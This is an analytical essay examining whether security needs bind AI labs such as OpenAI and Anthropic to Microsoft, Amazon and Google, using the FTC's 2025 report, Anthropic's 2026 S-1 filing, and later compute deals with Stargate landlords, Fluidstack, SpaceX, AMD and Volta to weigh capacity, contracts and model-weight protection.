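Labs and their cloud suppliers publish little of their contracts with each other. Most of what outsiders know comes from the confidential papers behind the FTC's 2025 staff report and the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Both sources contain a lot of information about money. If security helped draw the labs to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, one of these sources might contain evidence of it.

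### What the FTC asked for

The FTC used its section 6(b) power, which lets it require answers from companies without investigating a particular offence. It chose Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic because press reports suggested they were the largest. Each company had to provide its agreements, including any side letters, and explain every strategic reason for the deal that it had discussed internally. The FTC also asked how much influence each company had over its partner, how the deal might affect competition, and what senior managers had written since January 2022 about exclusivity and access to computing.

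A company that chose its partner partly for security should have said so when the FTC asked for its reasons. But the FTC didn't ask specifically about security, and because its staff were studying competition, they could have left such an answer out of their report.

### Shares, influence and a promise to spend

By the time the FTC published its findings, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received shares or a right to some of the labs' profits. According to press reports, they also received a portion of the labs' revenue. Some of the five companies thought the cloud partner might eventually buy the lab, although others were less keen on the idea.

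Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes, but a cloud company can influence a lab in other ways. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. When Microsoft gave up the seat, a spokesperson promised regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This is one of the few mentions of security in the FTC's account, and the spokesperson didn't explain what the collaboration would involve.

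Several partnerships limited how far the lab could share the benefits with other cloud companies, while others aimed at equal treatment. One cloud company wanted prompt access to new models and equal terms on price and marketing. It also wanted the lab's salespeople to earn as much from a sale on its cloud as from a sale elsewhere.

The labs also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's servers, which the FTC called circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, which has to spend $800 million of it with that company. If the computing costs $500 million to provide, the company has paid a net $700 million for a $1 billion stake. The actual promises were large compared with the investments. Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested, and at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

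The internal papers suggest that several of the companies saw the investment and the spending promise as linked, although at least one cloud company said publicly that a separate team had decided on each. One cloud company listed the spending promise first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that building for its partner carried little risk, because it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

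The labs' reasons for these partnerships are also clear. At least one company believed that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that a cloud partnership was an important way to get enough computing power. In 2023, developers without a large contract were waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds. Partners also got discounts, some much bigger than certain publicly advertised ones, and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

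Security appears in one of the internal papers. A cloud company worried that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop the technology it needed to "build, operate, and secure" AI applications. It expected to learn about this from the lab, which is the reverse of the claim that the lab depends on the cloud company's expertise.

### What it costs to leave

The FTC found that contracts and technology could make it hard for a lab to change providers. A lab that has promised to spend billions with one cloud has less money for another, and it may have to stay to get its next investment. It may also have to pay a fee to move its data out.

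OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud gives an idea of the technical work involved in changing providers. It agreed to the move in July 2019, and a change to its public code labelled "move to azure" suggests that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. OpenAI and its models were much smaller then. A similar move today might be faster because the tools are better, or slower because there is much more to move.

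Chips also make it harder for a lab to switch clouds, because code written for one type of chip may not work on another. NVIDIA's software platform works only with NVIDIA's chips, and Amazon's software for Trainium works only with Amazon's chips. According to the FTC, a lab could use Trainium or Google's TPUs only through the company that designed them, so a lab that left that company's cloud also had to give up its chips. This has become less true of TPUs. According to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centers in four states.

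The FTC's discussion of switching costs covers contracts, data and software, but not repeating audits or building a new hardened site. Labs may still have faced those costs. In 2024 no lab claimed to have state-grade security, so a lab that changed providers would have had little of it to rebuild.

### How Microsoft's exclusive supply ended

OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in July 2019. Microsoft then built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, which it ranked among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world when it announced the machine in May 2020. The FTC recounts that the two companies renewed the arrangement in January 2023, when Microsoft said its cloud would run all of OpenAI's research, products and programming interface.

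Neither company seems to have given security as a reason for relying on a single host. In 2019 OpenAI explained its deal with Microsoft as a way to develop new supercomputing technology together.

OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft loosened as OpenAI turned to Google's cloud and then to Amazon's. In February 2026, OpenAI signed a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, which raised the question of whether OpenAI was breaking its exclusive terms with Microsoft, according to Chatly's *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity*. Amazon supplies OpenAI with chips and sells OpenAI's agent platform, so capacity and sales explain much of the agreement.

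Microsoft and OpenAI settled the conflict on 27 April 2026. Some sources give the date as July, but *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) described the new terms in April. OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to provide the capabilities they need.

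Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, and Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Investors evidently expected some of OpenAI's business to move from Microsoft.

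OpenAI wanted more hosts and got them, despite the added risk to its weights, but this doesn't prove that security didn't affect its choice of clouds. The April terms are mainly about where OpenAI may sell its products. The copies of a model that answer customers' questions are already the hardest to protect, and a lab could spread those across several clouds while keeping its newest, unreleased model in one. The terms don't show where OpenAI trains its newest model, or why.

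Some of OpenAI's deals in 2025 and 2026 were with Google and Amazon. A lab can stop depending on Microsoft, Amazon or Google and still depend on the other two. The share of a lab's computing that goes to companies outside these three therefore matters more than Microsoft's loss of exclusivity in judging whether labs depend on large cloud companies.

### Anthropic's promises to three clouds

Anthropic's prospectus is useful here because it gives figures for the company's promises. To sell shares to the public in the US, a company has to file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business and the main risks for investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November.

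Sean took these minimums from the amendment of 2 November and worked out the yearly averages:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown quickly. Its 2023 contract with Amazon averaged $0.8 billion a year, and the new one averages nearly 14 times as much. The minimum commitment to Microsoft is now 50% higher than the $30 billion announced in November 2025, a figure given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The commitment to Google was about $114.5 billion in the original filing, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), and rose by almost $7 billion in a week.

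The Google figure is also well below the $200 billion over five years that news outlets reported earlier in 2026. Zinner couldn't tell from the filing whether the two numbers covered the same agreements. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031 by suppliers including Google. It leaves this out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery and price.

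The three minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had promised to spend on computing and infrastructure. That commitment rose to $900.9 billion in the next amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). More than two-thirds of the spending is outside these three contracts, though some of it may still reach the same companies, for example through chips. Even so, Anthropic would be unlikely to plan to spend this much elsewhere if it could trust only hyperscalers with its weights.

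### What happens if Anthropic wants to leave

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the computing. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, which the contracts call a true-up. Zinner adds that there are some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can cancel any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract for which Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity.

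These terms could make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a host whose security it came to doubt. Suppose it spent $11 billion a year with Amazon for four years and then decided that Amazon's buildings weren't safe enough for its best model. It would have spent $44 billion and would still owe $66 billion. Repeating its security work at a new host would cost far less than that, even if it came to several billion dollars. Anthropic could get some value from the remaining computing by using it for older or less sensitive models, but it would need another host for its best one.

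Anthropic's ability to cancel would depend on how the contract defined a breach. If the contract set no security standard and only required reasonable care, Anthropic might have to argue in court about what counts as reasonable care when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. The Microsoft contract raises a similar question about delivery. If it said that a hall had to pass a security inspection before it counted as delivered, Anthropic could refuse one that failed.

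Anthropic has another reason to care about such clauses, because Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of this rented capacity was arriving late, Sean reported. A lab that chose Microsoft for its guards and vetted staff could have its weights stored in a building that another company guards, unless the contract ruled this out.

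The dependence claim may therefore reverse cause and effect. A lab signs a contract for computing capacity, and once it owes the money, it has to make those clouds secure enough for its weights. It then depends on the cloud company for security, even though security had little to do with why it chose that company.

### Who can put pressure on Anthropic

Google and Amazon have attached conditions to some of their investment in Anthropic. In spring 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on certain agreements with other computing suppliers. Amazon bought $5 billion of the shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as its computing arrangement with Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Zinner also describes $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans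 from Amazon. They were supposed to convert into shares but couldn't, because Amazon would have exceeded its 12% ownership limit. Google's limit is 14.99%, and each company can waive its own.

Amazon releases money as computing capacity grows, and Google releases it as Anthropic earns more, which suggests that the investors wanted to encourage growth. Neither condition depends on how well Anthropic or the host protects the weights. An investor with billions of dollars in a lab has a reason to care about theft, since a stolen model might be worth much less. Amazon once reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But a capacity target is easier to put in a contract than a security level, because both sides can count the chips.

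The cloud companies do not formally control Anthropic. They are among the strategic business partners that, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), hold most of a class of non-voting shares. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the directors, and Anthropic's seven founders will together have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A cloud company that wanted to keep Anthropic from leaving would have to rely on its contract, chips and money.

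Cloud companies' funding may now do less to tie labs to them. The FTC found that these companies were by far the largest source of funding for the two labs. But by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It also planned to raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before fees by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. It will need much of this money to pay suppliers, since $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due within a year. Anthropic still has more choice than it did when it took $2.55 billion from Google, yet it signed or enlarged contracts with all three clouds within about a year, for the obvious reason that they had capacity to sell.

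Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic considers a shortage of computing a major risk to its business. Anthropic warned investors that Microsoft, Amazon and Google also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs", and might learn things about its business that could help them compete. To depend less on any one supplier, Anthropic spent years building software that moves work between different clouds and chips.

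Anthropic's prospectus also lists cyber threats among its China-related risks, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*. But the supplier risks that Forlini describes are commercial, and Anthropic responds to them by spreading its work more widely across suppliers. This makes sense for a company afraid of running out of chips, though one mainly afraid of spies would have a reason to concentrate its work with fewer of them.

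### Where security appears in the deals

The table groups the main public terms by what each deal offered and includes related arrangements for government customers. Labs and cloud companies may have had other reasons for signing.

| Agreement | Capacity and price | Money | Sales | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | A supercomputer for OpenAI alone | Most of Microsoft's reported $13.75 billion | OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products | Microsoft advertises its cloud's security to customers who use the models |
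| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | Trainium chips | A $50 billion agreement | OpenAI's agent platform on Amazon's cloud | Accredited regions for government customers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, April 2026 | New data centers and chips | A capped share of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI may sell on any cloud | Joint work on using AI for cybersecurity |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts | $13 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | Claude on Amazon's Bedrock | Accredited regions for government customers |
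| Google and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | TPUs | $10 billion in 2026, up to $20 billion more | Claude on Google's cloud | None in the reported terms |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, 2025 | Computing on Microsoft's cloud | Up to $5 billion | Microsoft buys access to Claude | None in the reported terms |

Security does appear, but mostly as something for customers. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft get the protections of Microsoft's cloud, and a government agency gets a cloud region that has passed its checks. In the April announcement, Microsoft said it would work with OpenAI on chips, data centers and using AI to improve cybersecurity, which the two companies could sell as a product. None of the entries is a promise to protect the lab's weights from theft.

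The entries about capacity and money are enough to explain why each deal exists. The record contains no case of a lab turning down a cheaper supplier because the supplier couldn't guard the weights.

The government arrangements come closest to showing that security needs tie labs to large cloud companies, but accreditation protects the government's data and doesn't explain why a lab would train its models on the same company's cloud.

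### Why the silence is weak evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep security terms secret. A public contract that listed the number of guards, the alarms and the inspection dates would help a thief plan a break-in. It could also embarrass the lab, since customers might notice that the contract required protection against criminals but not against states.

Anthropic's contracts with cloud companies could contain security terms that its public filing doesn't show. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 documents Anthropic attached to its S-1. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, a chip lease, and two office leases, but no contract for hosting Anthropic's models, which is where the security duties would most likely be. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it attached, including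 chip prices and Google's revenue targets. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

Security could also shape a lab's choice without appearing in any contract. A lab might reject six of ten possible suppliers because their buildings were not secure enough, then bargain with the other four over price. The contract would deal only with price, even though security had ruled out most of the suppliers. A careful company might reasonably buy computing this way, but the explanation fits Anthropic less well because it has reported uneven security among its providers.

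A rough calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that security did or didn't influence a lab's choice of cloud. Suppose also that public documents would fail to mention it 80% of the time if it did, and 95% of the time if it didn't. Having found no mention, that person should put the chance that security played a part at

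(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

The estimate falls only from 50% to 46%. It could fall much further if the full contracts and the negotiators' notes were public and also didn't mention security. If security had mattered, those documents might omit it only 10% of the time, and the same calculation would then give less than 10%. All these percentages are guesses, but the results differ because the full contracts and notes would be expected to contain much more than what is public now.

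The FTC's staff had better information than the public does, because they asked for the full agreements and all the reasons for them. Their omission of security as a reason is therefore slightly stronger evidence than the same omission in the prospectus. But their evidence stops in September 2024, when the contracts were a small fraction of their present size and the labs' security work was still mostly aimed at criminals. A lab choosing a host for a much more dangerous model in 2026 might have given security more weight.

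Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence than what the documents leave out. The company divided its commitments among three clouds and committed a larger sum outside those contracts, which outsiders can know without seeing any confidential clauses. The bids a lab turned down would be the best evidence of whether security changed any of these choices. A rejected bid with a lower price and a poor security review would show what the lab was willing to pay for protection, which can't be learned from a signed contract that contains only the winning supplier's terms.

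## Building their own and using other suppliers

A lab that wants to rely less on Microsoft, Amazon and Google can design its own chips, have data centers built for it, or rent from smaller and newer companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried more than one of these. Each option changes who can get near the weights, usually by adding more companies.

### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its first AI chip, on 24 June 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking, and the electronics company Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Jalapeño is only for inference. The company will keep using accelerators from NVIDIA and others widely for both training and inference, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

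The chip makes OpenAI less dependent on NVIDIA, but does much less to reduce its dependence on the companies that host its computing, because the chips will sit in other companies' data centers, including Microsoft's. Broadcom's chief executive said in the June announcement that Jalapeño would go into data centers "with Microsoft and other partners". Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) inspected the chip in OpenAI's labs and reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that neoclouds would run it too, and that most of the early output would come at the end of 2027.

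OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could still help with security. When a lab rents Google's or Amazon's accelerators, the host vouches for its own hardware. Because OpenAI designs Jalapeño, it could put its own signing key into each chip at the factory and check the attestations itself, without relying on NVIDIA or the data center's owner to vouch for the accelerator.

OpenAI has not said that it built any of this. Its June announcement and August results cover speed, energy use and how programmers write for the chip, but don't mention attestation, encrypted memory or a signing key. The same is true of its talk at the Hot Chips conference, judging by the slide-by-slide account in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

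This silence is weaker evidence than it would be for a chip on general sale. NVIDIA advertises its security features because customers choose chips partly on them, whereas OpenAI is its own customer and may withhold details to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* describes a team responsible for key management, hardware enclaves and confidential computing on GPUs. Trusted accelerators also came first on the list of proposals that OpenAI published in 2024, so it would be surprising if its own chip lacked them. But the chip went from initial design to manufacturing in only nine months, and the team might have left some security features for the second generation, which is already well into development.

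Shan and colleagues describe a pair of racks, one holding 128 Jalapeño chips and the other the AMD processors that control them. Cables run across the front between the two racks, eight for each pair of trays. The model's weights presumably pass through these cables on their way to the Jalapeño chips. NVIDIA encrypts the equivalent connection. If OpenAI doesn't, a technician who could reach the front of the racks might be able to record the weights without opening a server.

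With Jalapeño, OpenAI also takes on supply-chain work that NVIDIA would otherwise do. Shan and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the main chip and that the memory probably comes from Samsung. Broadcom, Celestica and AMD supply other parts of the system. NVIDIA also relies on outside manufacturers, but it has been checking them for years on behalf of all its customers. OpenAI has to decide which Jalapeño parts to inspect and how, or pay one of its partners to do it.

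### The landlords of Stargate

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centers with partners that include Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Other companies own most of these data centers, though people often call them OpenAI's.

The first is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, and Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years, according to a news report quoted by Siegler. Oracle also owns the chips and rents the computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for the computers. If OpenAI wanted thicker walls or another set of doors, it might have to ask Oracle, which might have to ask Crusoe and Blue Owl.

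Renting from a hyperscaler doesn't always avoid this chain. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the developer QTS built the Atlanta site and leases it to Microsoft, and OpenAI probably trains models there. The companies in Abilene are less familiar, but in both places there is at least one other company between the lab and the owner of the building.

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI hoped a site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to own it. In January 2026 they compromised by each investing $500 million in SB Energy, which will build and operate the site. SoftBank will own the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. OpenAI says SB Energy will also "build, own, and operate" a data center on a former federal site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028.

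OpenAI is designing and developing Project Camellia, in Georgia, itself. It has contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, arriving in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). BTW Media calls it OpenAI's first independently developed data center and notes that OpenAI hasn't yet chosen who will build and run it. OpenAI could therefore include the SL5 standard's shielding, interlocking doors and closed halls in the original plans, when they are cheapest to add. The timing would also fit, since the standard is meant to provide protection against states by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI has announced commitments on electricity bills and water at Camellia, but apparently none on securing model weights.

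It is harder to find out who guards these sites. The best evidence is another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead*. This person oversees the design of barriers, secure doors and "man traps" (small lobbies whose two doors don't open together), and works with the architects while a site is being designed. They also train and audit the on-site security teams and manage outside contractors. OpenAI evidently wants its own staff to set the rules and check the work, while contractors or the operator's employees probably do much of the patrolling. The advertisement doesn't specify which sites the job covers, and OpenAI may have more say at some than at others.

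The advertisement also suggests that hyperscalers aren't the only source of this kind of experience. OpenAI wants at least seven years of leadership in data center security and offers up to $225,000 a year plus shares, which a lab can afford many times over. One regional lead can't replace a whole organisation of vetted guards, but labs can hire people who know how to build one, some of whom presumably learned how at Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

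Security seems to have played little part in the first round of choosing sites. OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects*, published in January 2025, asked bidders who would own the land, the power plant, the building and the chips, and who would operate the site. It also asked about floods, fires, permits and wetlands. It did not mention intruders, spies or staff vetting, even in its criteria for judging bids. OpenAI told bidders it would send further technical requirements later, and those may have covered security. But OpenAI most needed land with a big power connection, and it could plan the site's security afterwards.

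### Anthropic, Fluidstack and Google's guarantee

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced who owns and pays for five sites that the neocloud Fluidstack will lease for this plan. At each site, a separate company borrows money, constructs the building and rents it to Fluidstack, which then rents it to Anthropic. Developers such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 back these companies, and Fluidstack is a partner in two of them.

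Anthropic will own neither the buildings nor the chips, which have separate owners. Apollo and Blackstone helped arrange the debt, $34.5 billion by Epoch AI's count, for a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

| Site | Lab | Building | Chips | Who runs the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Crusoe and Blue Owl | Oracle | Someone other than Oracle |
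| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | SB Energy is building it | SoftBank | SB Energy |
| Former federal site | OpenAI | SB Energy | Unclear | SB Energy |
| Camellia, Georgia | OpenAI | OpenAI is developing it | Unclear | Undecided in mid-2026 |
| Five Fluidstack sites | Anthropic | Five project companies | A separate financing company | Fluidstack, at least in part |

Lenders doubted that Fluidstack could pay rent for ten years or more, so Google, which is not the landlord, promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stopped paying. The terms vary by site. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay to end the lease, with the money going towards the project's debt. In return for its promise, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

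Google's guarantee doesn't give its staff access to the building. But if Fluidstack failed, Google might become Anthropic's landlord, even though it competes with Anthropic and designed the chips inside. The change would come while Fluidstack was in trouble and its guards might be looking for other jobs. Anthropic could prepare by asking for the right to approve any new leaseholder, and for time to remove its model weights before anyone took over.

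The loans for the chips raise a similar problem. Broadcom, which has guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks if Anthropic defaults. A lender normally cares whether the collateral works, not what is stored on it. If any disks went with the racks, Anthropic would want to have encrypted every copy of the weights beforehand and to be able to destroy the keys remotely.

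Leasing whole sites has security advantages. The lab doesn't share a building with unknown tenants, and it can ask for the layout it wants before construction starts. Fluidstack's security chief also contributed to the SL5 draft, so the company at least knows what the standard requires. But each site has its own developer and construction crew, so someone who failed to get a spy hired at one of the five sites could try another.

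Neither Anthropic nor Fluidstack appears to have said who employs the guards. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays Fluidstack for operating services as well as space, at least at Lake Mariner, so Fluidstack is probably responsible for some of the work.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, from Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which had acquired his AI lab, xAI. Three months earlier Musk had publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic was badly short of computing power. It had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, but Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. SpaceX had more machines than xAI's users needed.

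Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). This would come to roughly $45 billion over three years. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The agreement also covers some capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training xAI's next model at the time.

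The 90-day clause lets Anthropic leave SpaceX far more easily than its contracts with Google and Amazon let it leave them. If Anthropic came to distrust SpaceX's security, it could give notice and remove its model weights the same day, though it would still owe about $3.75 billion.

Because of the same clause, SpaceX seems unlikely to harden the site, since that would take a long commitment and SpaceX can't count on having this tenant next spring. The contracts that labs can leave most easily are therefore unlikely to come with state-grade security. SpaceX can also give notice, and a lab with three months to move its customers elsewhere may not have time to vet the next host. Musk has said that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) called this a new form of supply chain risk in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

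What Anthropic did to protect its weights at Colossus is not public. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, the two companies' announcements don't mention data isolation, customer-held keys, or what happens if the operator is hostile. That post is a polemic, and a press announcement is a poor place to look for such details. Still, Anthropic was to get the machines within a month. The SL5 draft allows labs six months to switch to sites that are already hardened, so a month leaves time for the protections a tenant can set up itself, and perhaps an inspection, but not for much construction.

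Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The site mixes different types of GPU, which made it poorly suited to training xAI's own models. The mix also complicates security, because a model that runs on every type of GPU there is only as safe as the least secure type.

### A chip maker and a very young cloud

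Anthropic's July 2026 deal with AMD is different because AMD supplies the chips but doesn't house them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that Anthropic will buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that the first machines should arrive in the first half of 2027. Anthropic still needs someone to house the chips. It might put them in a building it already uses, in which case it would gain some leverage over NVIDIA without giving another data center operator access to its weights.

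Anthropic would still have more security work to do. It already uses NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and AMD's chips will be a fourth kind, with their own firmware and their own way of proving what they are running. AMD's racks include chips that encrypt traffic, which should help protect data moving between machines. Anthropic's staff will have to learn how all of this works and where it fails.

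The deal with Volta went furthest from the established companies. The site is in Norway, belongs to the bitcoin miner Bitdeer, and will have 133 megawatts of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传Anthropic签署100亿美元算力大单 持续扩充AI基础设施* (2026). Former executives of the investment company Brookfield started Volta in January 2026, seven months before the deal. Volta's chief executive wouldn't name the customer, but people familiar with the matter said it was Anthropic. The writer Ed Zitron doubted whether the companies would ever carry out the contract, according to 钟's *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (2026).

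If they do, Volta will be a good test of how far hardware can make up for a host's inexperience. Vera Rubin encrypts the connections within a whole rack, so Volta's administrators should be unable to read the weights even if a spy recruits one of them. A state could still target the building, the deliveries or the repair technicians, and Volta is less than a year old, so it has had little time to vet anyone. Anthropic would also rely on Norway, not the United States, for any official help with background checks.

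### Capacity first

These deals are strong evidence against the idea that security keeps labs with the hyperscalers. Within about three months, Anthropic agreed to put its models in a building owned by a rival lab's parent company and signed up with a cloud startup that had barely opened. Both choices are hard to reconcile with a belief that only Microsoft, Amazon and Google can be trusted with weights. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the scramble to demand the company didn't expect, and Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, likens Anthropic's purchases to a "hedging strategy".

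This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, Colossus 1 serves customers, and a copy of a model that answers the public's questions is exposed wherever it runs. Anthropic might be much less strict about those copies than about a model in training. Second, while chips are scarce, a lab's choice of host doesn't show which hosts it would prefer if it had more options. If chips became plentiful, a lab might drop the hosts it trusted least, and the 90-day clause would let Anthropic drop SpaceX quickly.

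OpenAI also explains its choice of suppliers in economic terms. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as suppliers. She writes that having a credible choice among them lets OpenAI go where performance per dollar is best and "maintain pricing discipline". She doesn't mention protecting weights, either as a reason to choose a supplier or as a drawback of having so many. This isn't surprising in a piece about economics, but OpenAI still has to weigh the economic benefits of having many suppliers against the security of its weights.

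### More suppliers, more copies

Adding another cloud host gives a lab more bargaining power but also gives thieves another place to try to steal its model. In the invented example from earlier, the yearly chance of theft is 10% through the lab itself and 2% through each host, so going from two hosts to three raises the total chance by about 1.7 percentage points. If the third host lets the lab negotiate $0.5 billion a year off its bills, the lab comes out ahead as long as a theft would cost it less than about $29 billion (0.5 / 0.0173). A loss of that size is plausible for a company whose main asset is its best model, so the decision could go either way.

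Now suppose the third host has machines that the lab can't get anywhere else and that would bring in $10 billion of profit a year. The lab should then refuse only if the theft would cost more than about $580 billion, so it could take espionage seriously and still accept. This is closer to Anthropic's position in May 2026, when it was limiting its customers' usage because it lacked computing power.

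Bargaining power, unlike capacity, comes mostly from adding a second qualified supplier. A fifth or sixth adds very little, but each new host adds nearly as much risk as the last. A lab that wanted only lower prices would stop at two or three hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone well past this, which suggests that they want more capacity and that the risk should grow more slowly if the shortage ends.

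The calculation includes only the lab's own losses. If a state stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, most of the victims would never have done business with the lab. Including their losses would lower the acceptable number of hosts, but a lab has no commercial reason to include them. This is a better argument for outside security requirements than anything in the labs' contracts.

Suppliers also differ in how much risk they add. AMD can compete with NVIDIA for a lab's chip orders without access to the lab's model weights. A new host can run last year's model, or a small one, while the lab assesses the host's security. Theft of such a model would be embarrassing but probably not a disaster.

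### Keeping the best model at a few sites

A lab can compromise by training and testing its most capable model at one or two well-guarded sites and using all its other hosts for less important models. Several suppliers still compete for most of its spending, and a thief could steal the best weights from only a few places.

OpenAI has come closest to saying that it keeps its best model at a small number of sites. In an older post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI called unreleased model weights "paramount to protect" and described a series of research environments dedicated to developing and securing frontier models. But environments can share a building or span several, and OpenAI didn't say how many sites held these weights or whether it kept them away from particular hosts. Anthropic's plans for isolated environments suggest a similar approach, but neither lab appears to have publicly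 promised to limit its best model to a few sites.

Some separation happens anyway, for engineering reasons. Jalapeño can't train models, and Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training. A lab that uses such hardware only to serve customers will have no partly trained frontier model there to steal. The lab still has to decide whether to keep finished but unreleased models off those machines, because testing them is also inference.

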